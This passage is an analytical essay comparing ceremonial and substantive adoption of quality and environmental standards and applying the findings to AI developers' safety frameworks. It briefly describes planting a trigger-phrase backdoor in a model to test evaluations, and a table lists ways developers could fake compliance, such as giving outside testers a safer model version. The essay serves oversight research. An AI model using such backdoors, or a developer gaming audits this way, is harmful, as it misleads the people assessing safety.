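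Share prices followed the same timing. In *The Long-Run Stock Price Performance of Firms with Effective TQM Programs*, Hendricks and Singhal (2001) found no difference in share performance between quality award winners and comparison firms during a five-year implementation period. Over the next five years, the winners' shares outperformed those of various comparison groups by 38% to 46% on average.

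The winners and the other firms did not differ in the early years, which counts against the idea that the winners had been the better performers all along. But the judges may have picked companies whose results had just begun to improve, because the Baldrige criteria include a focus on results. A car maker that gives a supplier a prize may also be planning to buy more from it. In both cases, the award would be followed by growth even if TQM had contributed little.

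Award winners are also unusual. Hendricks and Singhal think that most firms claim to have implemented TQM but few have done so effectively. Their results are evidence about those few, and they share Kolesar's view of the other firms.

### Profits after certification

Certification is easier to identify than an effective TQM programme because a firm either has a certificate or doesn't. Corbett, Montes-Sancho and Kirsch (2005), in *The Financial Impact of ISO 9000 Certification in the United States*, combined a register of American certificates with the accounts of 7,238 listed manufacturers from 1987 to 1997. The two sources had no common identifier, so matching them took more than two years. Of these manufacturers, 1,103 had obtained at least one certificate, and 554 of those had adequate accounts and a close match among the uncertified firms.

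A firm usually takes between six and eighteen months to prepare for certification, so Corbett and colleagues took the accounts from two years before the certificate as their starting point. In their main analysis, the match had to be in the same industry, with between half and twice the assets and a return on assets within 10% of the certified firm's. (Return on assets is operating income divided by assets.) They then calculated

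abnormal performance = change in the certified firm's return − change in its match's return.

Suppose Aldermoor earns 15% on its assets two years before certification and 16% three years after it, while the return of a similar valve maker without a certificate falls from 15% to 12%. Aldermoor's return has risen by one point, but its abnormal performance is four points because the other firm's return fell by three.

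Corbett and colleagues found that three years after certification, the average abnormal gain was 3.94 percentage points, about a quarter of the 15.7% that the certified firms had earned at the start. In many cases, the certified firms' returns had hardly risen, while those of their matched firms had fallen substantially. Corbett and colleagues suggest that the standard helps a firm maintain its profitability more than increase it, which is plausible for a standard that any competitor can adopt.

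They repeated the analysis with six ways of choosing the comparison firms. The average three-year gain ranged from 2.3 to 9.0 points and was statistically significant every time. It is therefore fairly certain that a gap exists, but much less certain how large it is.

The three-year figures come from only 147 of the 554 firms. Because the accounts ended in 1997, a firm needed a certificate by 1994 to have three later years of data. These firms were therefore early adopters by American standards. If the two-stage model is right, they probably benefited most, and firms certified in 1997 may have gained less.

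The timing of the gain matters more for telling real use from ceremony. Certified firms pulled ahead while preparing for certification and in the year they received it, by 2.1 points on average across all 554 firms. In the main analysis, no single year after certification brought a clear further gain. Gains from setting up a system can outlast its use, as Boiral found with environmental systems, so a lasting profit advantage doesn't show that a firm still uses the system.

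Results from other countries are less favourable. Corbett and colleagues cite studies that found no effect on financial performance in Brazil and Spain. They also cite a study of Basque firms, which found that more profitable firms were more likely to seek certification but did not become more profitable as a result. Corbett and colleagues attribute their own clearer result to a much larger database, a longer period and better matching. Differences between the countries could also have contributed.

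Levine and Toffel (2008), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, examined outcomes beyond profits in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 California companies. Companies that adopted ISO 9001 were far less likely to go out of business than those that did not. Among the survivors, sales, employment, payroll and average annual earnings grew faster at adopters than at non-adopters.

Comparing only survivors may understate certified companies' advantage. Suppose each group starts with ten weak companies. Three of the uncertified ones survive, but eight of the certified ones do because the certificate brings them orders. The certified survivors then include more weak companies, which lower their average growth.

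The same companies had slightly lower injury rates after adopting the standard, but their total injury costs did not fall. Orders won with a certificate could explain faster growth but wouldn't make a machine shop safer, so a large drop in injuries would have been good evidence that the work itself had changed. The small drop is weak evidence in either direction, because ISO 9001 is about quality and a firm can use it faithfully without becoming much safer.

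### Better systems or better-run firms

Selection bias arises when the firms that adopt a system already differ from those that don't. Take 100 valve makers, of which 40 are well run and grow by 8% a year, and 60 are badly run and grow by 2%. Suppose that certification has no effect at all on growth, and that 30 of the well-run firms and 10 of the badly run ones obtain a certificate. Average growth is then

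certified: (30 × 8% + 10 × 2%) ÷ 40 = 6.5%

uncertified: (10 × 8% + 50 × 2%) ÷ 60 = 3%.

The certified firms grow more than twice as fast, and the certificate has done nothing.

Two years before certification, the American manufacturers that later became certified earned 15.7% on their assets, while uncertified firms of the same size and industry earned 12.7%. Corbett and colleagues therefore also matched firms on past returns.

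Matching removes the bias only when good management already shows in the accounts. Suppose Aldermoor and its match both earn 15% under mediocre managers. Aldermoor then appoints a new production director, who drops the worst foundry, reorganizes the machine shop and applies for certification, all in the same year. The accounts from before her arrival don't reflect the change in management, so a researcher will attribute the results of everything she does to the certificate.

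Matching can also introduce error, because some of the comparison firms will have had an unusually good year when the researcher matched them. If a firm that normally earns 10% earns 16% that year, it can be matched with a certified firm that regularly earns 16%. When the comparison firm falls back to 10%, the certified firm appears to have gained six points on it, even though the certified firm's own earnings haven't changed.

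Corbett and colleagues checked whether the comparison firms had been matched at a temporary peak, in which case their returns should have been improving the year before. They found some sign of this when they matched on returns alone, but not when they also matched on size. That is reassuring, but the check covers only one year. The comparison firms' returns also fell back while the certified firms' returns barely moved, which is the pattern this error would produce, so it may account for part of the gain.

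Corbett and colleagues accept that other changes in management probably contributed. They also suggest that some firms may have a "gene for good management" that has no effect until certification switches it on. For example, the new production director at Aldermoor might have wanted for years to drop the foundry, but needed the complaint records to persuade the owners. In a firm without such a person, the same standard would produce only paperwork. This would explain why reasonable people can disagree about whether ISO 9000 improves anything, but it can't be tested from the accounts, because Corbett and colleagues did not measure how thoroughly each firm implemented the standard.

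### An experiment in Indian textile plants

An experiment avoids this kind of selection by assigning the practices at random. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) reports one such experiment, with 17 firms near Mumbai that wove cotton cloth. Quality control in their plants was poor, and staff spent a lot of time finding and mending faulty cloth. An international consulting firm spent a month diagnosing problems in 20 plants, then four more months helping managers at 14 of them, chosen at random, to introduce better practices.

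The consultants had a list of 38 practices for running a factory, controlling quality and managing stocks. Several closely resemble TQM and ISO 9001 requirements, such as recording each defect by type and having managers meet regularly to review the records and decide what to do. The share of the 38 practices in use rose by about 38 percentage points in the plants that received the full help and by 12 points in the others.

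Productivity in the plants with full help rose by 17% in the first year relative to the others. The plants with full help also had fewer defects and held less inventory, and within three years their owners had opened more plants. The firms received no certificate or prize, so a better reputation with customers can't explain the gain, though it might explain the faster growth in California.

This is the best evidence that practices of this kind can cause better results when staff really use them. It doesn't show how large the gain would be elsewhere, because the study covered only twenty plants, the firms had agreed to take part, and the plants started from a low level. A firm like Aldermoor, which already tests every valve, would presumably gain less. The consultants were also in the plants for months, whereas a certification auditor visits for a few days and isn't there to help.

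Bloom and colleagues returned to the plants nine years after the experiment (*Do Management Interventions Last?*, 2020). About half of the practices the plants had adopted during the experiment were gone, although these plants still used clearly more of them than the comparison plants did. Firms often attributed the losses to a manager's departure or directors' lack of time. Substantive adoption had declined considerably even where the practices had been profitable. Like 3M, the weavers had no certificate that gave them a reason to keep up the paperwork.

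### When the label pays by itself

The Indian firms benefited from practices that had no label, but two American studies suggest that companies and their managers can also benefit from a label even when the practices contribute little.

Barry Staw and Lisa Epstein (2000), in *What Bandwagons Bring*, studied large American companies that had been linked in published reports with quality, teams and employee empowerment, all popular management techniques at the time. They also measured whether the companies had implemented TQM. Companies associated with these techniques did not perform better economically, but they were more admired, were seen as more innovative and better managed, and paid their chief executives more.

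The two pairs of researchers identified adopters differently, which could explain why this result seems to directly contradict Hendricks and Singhal's. A company can get into articles about quality by giving speeches, whereas an award normally requires someone to examine the company or at least buy from it. Both results could be correct if most of the companies in the press had shallow programmes and most of the award winners had deep ones.

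The pay result also suggests why a company might keep an ineffective programme. If the board pays a chief executive more because the company appears progressive, the executive gains from the programme whether or not it cuts defects. The evidence is a correlation, and companies that are good at publicity may also be admired for other reasons. But it supports Meyer and Rowan's claim that an organization can gain standing from a structure regardless of its effect on the work.

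*The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard*, by Ann Terlaak and Andrew King (2006), uses eleven years of data on American manufacturing plants. Plants grew faster after they obtained a certificate, and improvements in their operations did not account for the growth. The effect was larger where buyers had more trouble learning about suppliers. The signalling account predicts this, because a buyer who can easily inspect a valve maker has little need for its certificate. If the signal is accurate because certification costs careless firms more than careful ones, buyers are also right to respond to it.

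Corbett and colleagues seem to disagree, because they attribute the gain in profits mainly to productivity. Their evidence is that production costs, which started at 63% of sales, fell by 3.28 percentage points more at certified firms than at their matches. Sales growth improved only weakly and briefly.

That ratio can fall because of higher prices as well as lower costs. Suppose a valve costs Aldermoor $63 to make and sells for $100. The ratio falls from 63% to 59.7% if a cheaper process cuts the cost to $59.70, but also if the cost stays at $63 and the certificate allows Aldermoor to charge $105.50. Corbett and colleagues mention relief from price pressure as one possible benefit of certification, but their data can't separate it from productivity. A researcher would need figures on physical output, such as valves per hour or leaks per thousand, to tell the two apart.

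### Results by depth of use

Most of the comparisons so far put every adopter in one group. Aravind and Christmann (2011), in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, separated them by how well they had implemented ISO 14001, the environmental standard. Certified facilities as a group did not differ significantly from uncertified ones in environmental performance, and neither did those that had implemented the standard poorly. Facilities that had implemented it well performed better than their uncertified counterparts.

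The result by quality of implementation fits the conclusion that the standard works for facilities that use it, but that so many certified facilities don't use it that the average hides the effect. A researcher who had compared only certified and uncertified facilities would have concluded that the standard doesn't work. Aravind and Christmann see certification without use as a threat to the certificate's value, because outsiders can't rely on it to identify facilities with better environmental performance.

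Selection bias remains possible here too, because better-run facilities may be better both at implementing standards and at controlling pollution. The bias would now come from which facilities decide to implement the standard thoroughly, rather than which decide to certify.

Yin and Schmeidler (2008), in *Why Do Standardized ISO 14001 Environmental Management Systems Lead to Heterogeneous Environmental Outcomes?*, tried to measure how widely implementation varies. In 2005 and 2006 they sent a questionnaire to 3,196 holders of ISO 14001 certificates in the United States and received 421 replies, 356 of them usable. Respondents rated how far they had integrated the standard into daily operations, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (to a very large extent). About 40% of facilities scored 4 or more, and about 32% reported a medium extent or less, including almost 11% that admitted making very little effort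 or none.

These percentages are among the few direct estimates of ceremonial adoption, and the 11% is probably too low. The respondents were the facilities' environmental managers, who have reasons to speak well of the system they run. About one in eight of those contacted replied, and managers whose systems exist only on paper have little motive to respond. The figure also applies to an environmental standard in one country, and there is no simple way to adjust it to estimate the rate for ISO 9001.

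On another five-point scale, respondents rated how much their facilities' performance had improved since certification in up to ten areas, such as waste, fines and the use of electricity and water. Other things equal, facilities that scored one point higher on the integration scale reported about 0.2 points more improvement. Yin and Schmeidler separately asked whether facilities set specific performance goals, measured progress toward them and made sure they were met. The standard requires none of these practices. Facilities that scored one point higher on that scale reported about 0.3 points more improvement. A facility that scored 5 on both scales would report about 1.5 points more improvement than one that scored 2 on both.

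The larger figure for measured goals is relevant to means-ends decoupling. If a plant that inspects its waste store every week also has a target in tonnes and checks the total each month, it will at least notice when the inspections aren't helping. But given the margins of error, the difference between the two figures could be due to chance.

As in the hospital survey, the main weakness is that the same person rated both sides of the comparison, here the implementation and the improvement. Yin and Schmeidler tested statistically for this bias and found no sign of a serious problem. They had planned to use official records of toxic emissions as an independent measure, but most respondents left out the number needed to look up their facility.

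Studies of quality systems have also compared deeper and shallower adoption. Corbett and colleagues cite a survey by Naveh and Marcus in which American firms that went beyond the requirements of ISO 9000 benefited more from it. For TQM, Hendricks and Singhal treated an independent prize as a sign of a more mature programme than a supplier award. According to Quality Digest, winners of independent prizes outperformed their comparison companies by an average of 73%, while winners of supplier awards did so by 33%. Deeper adopters did better in all of these studies, but none of the studies assigned depth of adoption at random.

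### Complete systems without a certificate

If the benefit comes from using the system, a firm should be able to get it without a certificate. Darnall and Kim (2012), in *Which Types of Environmental Management Systems Are Related to Greater Environmental Improvements?*, examined this with a 2003 OECD survey. Managers of 4,187 manufacturing facilities in seven countries responded, about a quarter of those asked.

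Darnall and Kim counted an uncertified system as complete if the facility had a written environmental policy, performance indicators and goals, a training programme for employees, and internal audits. If it had only one, two or three of these, they counted the system as incomplete. They compared facilities in each of these groups, and facilities with ISO 14001 certificates, to facilities that had none of the four elements. The outcome was whether managers said the facility had reduced its environmental impact per unit of output over the previous three years.

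| Impact | Certified | Complete, uncertified | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of natural resources | reduced | reduced | reduced |
| Solid waste | reduced | reduced | reduced |
| Global pollutants, such as greenhouse gases | reduced | reduced | reduced |
| Local air pollution | reduced | reduced | no clear link |
| Waste water | reduced | no clear link | no clear link |

To deal with selection bias, Darnall and Kim estimated the decision to adopt a system together with its results, relying partly on whether local authorities had a programme to encourage such systems. If plants in towns with a programme adopt more often and pollute less than similar plants in other towns, better managers are a less likely explanation, since managers didn't choose the town's policy. This works only if the programmes don't reduce pollution in other ways and if managers accurately report whether a programme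 exists. Managers who pay attention to environmental matters are probably more likely to know about one.

The difference in the table between five impacts and four is weak evidence that the certificate itself adds anything. Each entry records whether a link passed a test of statistical significance, and a link can narrowly pass in one group and narrowly fail in another even if it is about equally strong in both. The link between complete uncertified systems and local air pollution passed only a lenient test.

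The result for uncertified systems is more informative, because a facility without a certificate has less to show customers and so has less reason to maintain a system that nobody uses. These systems were associated with reductions in most of the five impacts, and even incomplete systems were associated with reductions in three. This suggests that partial adoption can have real benefits, although managers again reported both the systems and the results.

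Darnall and Kim cite estimates that certification costs between $29 and $88 per employee on top of the cost of the system, or roughly $3,500 to $10,600 for a firm with Aldermoor's 120 staff. If a complete system brings most of the environmental benefit without a certificate, firms that pay for one are probably buying recognition, or the discipline of knowing that an auditor will return.

### What an average gain can hide

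Some writers cite the average gains as proof that firms generally use their quality systems. The average doesn't support this, because

average gain = share of real users × their gain + share of ceremonial adopters × their gain.

Corbett and colleagues' average of about four points is compatible with very different populations of firms:

| Ceremonial adopters | Their gain | Gain of the other firms | Average gain |
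|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4 points | 4 points |
| 40% | 1 point | 6 points | 4 points |
| 60% | 0 points | 10 points | 4 points |

In the second row, the ceremonial adopters gain a point from the label alone, in line with Terlaak and King's result, but in the third row they gain nothing.

A typical firm in the third case gains nothing from its quality system, but the median may not show this, because the difference in profits between a certified firm and its match also reflects new products, strikes, exchange rates and luck. Corbett and colleagues' test results imply that these individual differences had a standard deviation of about 12 or 13 points, three times the average gain. If the scatter follows a bell curve in both groups, the median in the third case is just under four points, almost the same as if every firm had gained four. Profit figures alone could therefore look good even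 if most certified firms never used their systems.

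## Signs that separate substantive from ceremonial adoption

An observer needs more direct evidence than profits to tell whether a particular firm's staff use its quality system. Researchers have mostly asked firms' own quality managers. The questions they settled on, along with findings from interviews, audits and comparisons of results, suggest six signs to look for at an AI developer.

### How researchers measure daily use

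*When does the ISO 9000 quality assurance standard lead to performance improvement?* (Naveh and Marcus, 2004) combined a case study of a telecommunications company with a survey of 1,150 North American companies. It found that the improvement associated with ISO 9000 depended on how far a firm had absorbed the standard into its ordinary work and how far it went beyond the minimum requirements.

*The effects of administrative innovation implementation on performance* (Naveh, Meilich and Marcus, 2006), a later analysis apparently of the same survey, includes the questions. It covers 1,150 certified facilities belonging to 885 companies. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how far staff used the ISO 9000 documents in daily practice, prepared for outside audits at the last minute, regularly ignored the system, found it an unnecessary burden, and had made it part of their routine. The researchers reversed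 the scores on the three unfavourable items and averaged all five.

Suppose Aldermoor's quality manager gives the documents a 4, last-minute preparation a 5, ignoring the system a 2, burden a 3 and routine a 4. After reversal, the 5 becomes a 1, the 2 becomes a 4 and the 3 stays the same, so the firm's score is

(4 + 1 + 4 + 3 + 4) ÷ 5 = 3.2.

A score of 3.2 is unremarkable, since the facilities in the survey averaged 3.7 with a standard deviation of 0.9. Yet the manager admitted that the firm leaves its audit preparation to the last minute, so the separate answers are more useful here than the average. Survey respondents tended to rate the five items alike. Mixed answers like these may be rare, or many respondents may have rated every item from one overall impression.

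Some of the items are also easier to check than others. Dates on the calibration records would show whether Aldermoor prepares at the last minute. Whether the system is a burden is harder to check because it is a matter of opinion, and a machinist who resents a procedure may still follow it every day.

Naveh and colleagues used two more scales. The first measured adaptation, meaning whether the facility had changed its system since certification, regularly updated the documents and changed its daily practice. The second measured whether the facility had used ISO 9000 as an opportunity to rethink how it did business and introduce other new practices. These scales correlated only weakly with daily use (0.22 and 0.27), so a facility that consults its documents every day may well never revise them.

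The researchers compared these scores with the improvements that respondents reported in defects, quality costs, productivity, delivery and customer satisfaction. For 304 companies they also used published accounts, which don't depend on the respondent's opinion of the system, and found a similar pattern.

### Heavy use without revision

Results were best at intermediate levels of use. Naveh and colleagues describe a large international company, which they call GCI Secor, whose staff concluded a year after certification that they had documented far too much and that employees were becoming paralysed. They also cite hospital research by Katz-Navon and others, in which too many safety procedures made patients less safe by interrupting the staff's daily work. In the survey, heavy use did much less harm at facilities that kept adapting the system or used it to introduce other improvements.

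A long set of procedures that everyone follows is therefore weaker evidence of a useful system than a shorter set that staff keep correcting. If Aldermoor's designers hold a full ten-day review for every longer thread, they are using the system, but a shorter review would probably serve the customer better.

The exact figures deserve some caution. When the researchers allowed the effect of use to depend on adaptation and rethinking, the share of variation in reported improvement that their model explained rose from 28% to 49%, an unusually large jump. They also give 0.17 as the smallest statistically significant correlation, but with 1,150 facilities it should be about 0.06. They acknowledge that cause and effect could also run the other way, because successful firms can afford to implement a standard well and struggling ones may work hard at it out of desperation.

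Pressure from customers and regulators isn't a sign of ceremonial adoption, since facilities that reported stronger pressure had somewhat better results than others. Holding several certificates isn't a good sign of substantive adoption either. Yin and Schmeidler found that facilities with another certificate besides ISO 14001, such as ISO 9001, reported no more environmental improvement than the rest, and in one of three analyses they reported significantly less.

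### Six signs

An AI developer's counterpart to a quality system is usually a frontier safety framework, a published policy on how the company tests for severe risks and what it will do when it finds them. The table applies each sign to these frameworks. Because partial adoption is common, an observer should apply the signs to one practice at a time, such as a particular test, before judging the whole company.

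| Sign | Evidence behind it | Likely form at an AI developer | Can an outsider see it? | How a developer could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and tools reach beyond senior staff | Kennedy and Fiss: hospitals had trained 88% of senior managers but 27% of staff | Engineers who build the models know the risk thresholds and can run the tests | Partly, by interviewing staff | Make everyone click through a short course |
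| Staff adapt the system to their own work | Naveh and colleagues: heavy use did less harm where facilities kept revising the system | Staff change a test when a new model can do things that the old test misses | Partly, by comparing published versions | Reword the document, or loosen a rule and call it learning |
| Use continues between audits | Boiral: many firms credited a good audit to knowing the date | Staff test models during training and before internal use, as well as before a launch | Rarely, without dated internal records | Backdate records, or run only the cheap tests regularly |
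| Findings change decisions | Bloom and colleagues: Indian mills adopted practices that included acting on defect records, and became more productive | A bad test result delays, restricts or cancels a release | Sometimes, if the company announces it | Give safety as the reason for a delay that had another cause |
| Money and authority back the system | Kolesar: managers earned bonuses for low costs, and almost nobody used the quality training | Safety staff have enough computing time and can stop a release | Rarely | Give someone the title and overrule every objection |
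| Performance holds up under unannounced checks | Duflo and colleagues: auditors put 85% of readings within the limit, backchecks 56% | Outside testers decide when and what to test, on the version that customers use | Yes, if the testers have access and may publish | Recognise the testers and give them a safer version |

Adaptation is the hardest of these signs to interpret, because weakening a rule is also a way of changing it. If Aldermoor replaces its ten-day review with a conversation and two sets of initials, the designer can still catch a thread that won't hold pressure, but nobody can if the firm drops the review altogether. An AI developer might similarly replace a slow test with a faster one that finds the same faults, or raise a risk threshold in the week a model crosses it. Even the second change could be honest, since a company may not notice that it set a threshold badly until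 a model reaches it. An observer would want to know what the company's own testers thought of the change and whether the new rule would still have stopped the cases the old one was written for.

A finding that changes a decision is stronger evidence of substantive adoption the more the firm gives up by making the change. Aldermoor's production director used the complaint forms to drop her cheapest supplier, and a firm that kept the forms for show would have had little reason to do that. If the forms had only led her to repaint a storeroom, the evidence would be much weaker. A system that has never changed a decision may still be substantive, because there may have been nothing wrong, but that explanation becomes less plausible as the number of tests grows.

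Training and authority aren't enough to show that adoption is substantive. 3M would have had both just as many employees were beginning to treat their projects as a formality. Someone who asked whether the projects still changed decisions might have noticed this earlier.

### What a sign is worth

A sign is useful only to the extent that substantive adopters show it more often than ceremonial ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact:

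odds of substance after seeing the sign = odds before × (share of substantive adopters that show it ÷ share of ceremonial adopters that show it).

As a hypothetical example, take 100 substantive and 100 ceremonial adopters. Suppose 60 of the substantive adopters and 15 of the ceremonial ones can show a costly decision that followed from a test result. Of the 75 firms that can show such a decision, 60 are substantive adopters, so seeing one raises the probability that a firm's adoption is substantive from 50% to 80%.

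The ceremonial firms then notice that customers ask for such examples, and they prepare some until 45 of them can show one. Now 105 firms can show an example, and 60 of them are substantive adopters, so the probability that a firm with an example is a substantive adopter is 60 ÷ 105, or 57%. If all 200 firms hold a certificate, holding one leaves the probability at 50%, however much the certificate cost.

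The share of firms that are substantive matters as much as the sign. If only 20 firms in 100 are substantive, 12 of them show the original sign, and so do 12 of the 80 ceremonial firms. An observer who finds the sign should then put the probability that the firm is substantive at 50%, compared with 80% in the first example. Two people who see the same evidence at a company can therefore reach different conclusions about it if one thinks ceremonial adoption is common and the other thinks it is rare.

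Several signs together can be stronger evidence than one, but the gain is usually smaller than it appears. If two independent signs each multiplied the odds of substantive adoption by 4, even odds would become 16 to 1, or 94%. But a company that prepares one example for visitors has probably prepared others. Suppose that among firms with the first sign, 80% of the substantive adopters and 60% of the ceremonial ones also show the second. The second sign then multiplies the odds by only 80 ÷ 60, and the probability rises from 80% to 84%. An observer learns more from a second sign that a different department would have to fake.

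Some signs are also easier to copy than others. A company can write a training course in a week, but two years of dated test records take two years to produce honestly and are hard to forge. Publishing a list of signs encourages companies to copy the easy ones, so assessors do better to announce in advance what kind of evidence they will check and choose the specific records on the day of the assessment.

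No study has measured how often substantive and ceremonial adopters show each of the six signs. To do so, a researcher would first need to classify firms by some independent method, such as a long period of unannounced observation. Until someone measures these rates, Bayes' rule is mainly useful for identifying which assumptions a conclusion depends on.

### Firms that keep quiet

Observers can also mistake a substantive adopter for a ceremonial one because it says little in public. In *Substantive Implementation with Symbolic Silence*, Carlos and Lewis (2015) presented evidence that companies sometimes keep quiet about an environmental credential they hold for fear of looking like hypocrites. The final version of the paper is *Strategic Silence* (Carlos and Lewis, 2017).

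The credential was membership of the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, a list intended to recognise companies that lead on sustainability. Carlos and Lewis write on the London School of Economics business blog that they searched members' sustainability reports, press releases and regulatory filings from 1999 to 2014 for mentions of this membership. The share of members that publicised it rose from 15% in the first year to 78% in the last.

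Companies were less likely to mention their membership in the Dow Jones Sustainability Index after an event that contradicted it, such as an oil spill or an environmental lawsuit. The chip maker Advanced Micro Devices belonged to the index for 14 consecutive years and reported its membership in all but two, when it faced a lawsuit over building a new campus in an environmentally sensitive area. According to Carlos and Lewis, the fear of seeming hypocritical was stronger at companies with a good environmental reputation and at those whose audience understood and valued the credential.

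The study is firm evidence that companies hide credentials, but weaker evidence that they hide good practice. Membership of an index reflects an outsider's judgement of a whole company, and a company that has just spilled oil may keep quiet about its membership because it doesn't deserve its place. The 2015 title treats membership as proof of implementation, but research on certificates gives reason to doubt that inference.

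Even so, a firm's silence about costly decisions should count for less than confirmation that it has none to show. In the first example above, 40 substantive and 85 ceremonial firms have none, so an observer who could verify that a firm was among them would lower the probability of substance from 50% to 32%. Now suppose that half of the 60 substantive firms with an example don't publish it, while all 15 ceremonial firms with one do. An observer who relies on publications would find nothing from 70 substantive and 85 ceremonial firms, so silence would lower the probability only to 45%.

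An AI developer could also have good reasons not to publish details of its safety practices. Details of how it tests whether a model can help someone make biological weapons might be useful to an attacker, and lawyers may advise a company that is being sued over an incident not to discuss its safeguards. A developer could address both concerns by showing its records to an outside assessor in confidence. Refusing to do even that would be stronger evidence of ceremonial adoption than public silence.

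### What limits the transfer to AI developers

The survey behind the measures of daily use drew on more than a thousand facilities, but only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI systems. With so few, one company's behaviour could decide whether a sign looks excellent or nearly useless. Suppose there were ten companies, five substantive and five ceremonial, and three of the substantive ones and one of the ceremonial ones showed a sign. Seeing the sign would raise the probability that a company was substantive from 50% to 75%. If two ceremonial companies showed it, the probability would be 60%, and if none did, it would be 100%. The real developers also read one another's frameworks, so a sign that reassures customers or governments is likely to spread quickly to all of them.

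Naveh and colleagues caution that firms may implement a system differently when nobody audits it. A certified valve maker has to keep at least its paperwork in order, but a developer whose framework is only its own promise could let even that lapse. Ceremonial adoption may therefore look different at such a developer, and perhaps be easier to spot for anyone with inside access.

Results are a much weaker check on an AI developer than on a manufacturer. Aldermoor receives 40 complaints a year, enough to notice within months whether its changes are working. Severe accidents with AI systems should be far rarer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a substantive adopter has a 1% chance of causing one each year and a ceremonial adopter has a 2% chance. The chance of ten years without an accident is then

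0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% for the substantive adopter, and

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82% for the ceremonial one.

From even odds, ten clean years would raise the probability of substance to just 53%, although the ceremonial company is twice as dangerous.

Some harms would also be hard to trace, since a developer might never find out that a criminal had used its model to plan a fraud or an attack. Smaller incidents are more frequent and so give more data, but a company that looks harder will find more of them. A developer that reports 30 incidents in a year may be more careless than one that reports three, or it may check its logs more carefully.

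Finally, nobody has shown how much most AI safety practices reduce the risk of severe harm. The experiment in Indian textile mills showed that the practices worked, so signs that a mill used them were also signs of better cloth. Without a comparable result for safety frameworks, the six signs can show at best that a developer follows its framework. The developer might follow it faithfully and be no safer, which Bromley and Powell call means-ends decoupling. Or it might be less safe, like the hospitals with too many procedures, if the required tests leave its engineers less time to notice problems the tests don't cover.

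Researchers can examine part of this link directly by planting a known fault in a model, for instance by training it to give dangerous instructions in response to an obscure phrase, and seeing whether the developer's usual tests find it. If the tests miss the fault, they probably don't protect anyone against similar ones. Finding it is some evidence that the tests work, though they might still miss faults that nobody thought to plant.

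## What AI developers' published safety documents and ratings show

A frontier safety framework is usually the first evidence an outsider can get about how an AI developer handles severe risks. Like Aldermoor's written procedures, it shows what the company promised, not what it did. It can still show how much the company promised, how firmly, and whether the company weakens its promises once keeping them becomes burdensome.

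### What the frameworks contain

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in 2024. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined them later. Twelve of the twenty had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Of the other eight, IBM instead summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its own devices, according to an earlier METR list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

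Most frameworks are built from if-then commitments. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" level of biological capability if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI tests its models for this and promises not to release one that reaches the level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the next level, "Critical", the company also promises safeguards during development.

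METR counted how many of the twelve frameworks contain each of nine elements:

| Element | Frameworks that contain it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on how people can use a released model | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight of the framework | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
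| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| When and how often to test | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing hard enough not to underestimate the model | 7 |

All twelve companies describe oversight and updating, which isn't surprising because any company can do so in general terms. Four frameworks have no condition for halting development, and honoring such a condition could be very expensive. The counts record only whether an element is present, so a vague halting condition counts as much as a precise one.

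The frameworks also cover different dangers. Google DeepMind's covers five, including misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend), while Meta's covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Cohere's deals mainly with more ordinary harms, such as malware and illegal discrimination.

At least six of the twelve developers have published new versions of their safety documents in 2026, so METR's counts are partly based on texts that are no longer in force.

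### How much the frameworks promise

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same twelve documents against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They work at or with SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 25% for sparse details, 50% for moderately good coverage, and up to 100% for exemplary treatment. Anthropic, for instance, scored 75% on having an executive responsible for risk, for its Responsible Scaling Officer, while three companies scored 25% and the other eight scored zero.

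The criteria fall into four groups with equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Anthropic's overall score is therefore

(26% + 21% + 41% + 49%) ÷ 4 = 34%,

the highest of the twelve. OpenAI scored 33%, the median was 18%, and Cohere was last with 8%.

Stelling and colleagues deliberately scored the frameworks against an ideal that no AI company has yet reached, so the scores aren't comparable to exam marks. A fairer benchmark is what they call the peer ceiling, the score a company would get by copying the best-scoring provision on each criterion from any of the frameworks. That score is 54%, three times the median.

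None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. Nine scored zero on having a process to find kinds of risk they hadn't already listed.

Safety frameworks score higher when their wording is firm than when it is discretionary. When xAI revised its framework in August 2025, it replaced "would" with "may" in several places, and its scores fell, though its practice could have stayed the same. Companies also have a legal reason to promise less than they intend to do, because California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework.

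A high score can also be misleading, because Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. A company could score well for having a precise threshold even if the threshold is so high that a dangerous model would fall below it. The company may also not follow its own framework.

The third-highest score, 24%, went to G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates whose framework SaferAI had helped to write. SaferAI's advice may have made the framework better, but the document may also have scored well because its writers knew what the assessors look for. Stelling and colleagues also suggest that companies further from the frontier may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

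### Copying or learning

The three pressures that DiMaggio and Powell say make organizations more alike are all present here. The Seoul commitments put companies under political pressure to publish a framework. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI places a similar requirement on companies that sign it. METR and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have published lists of what a framework normally contains, much as quality managers learn at conferences what a proper system looks like. Companies also borrow from one another. OpenAI's framework credits Meta for the criteria OpenAI uses to decide which risks to track.

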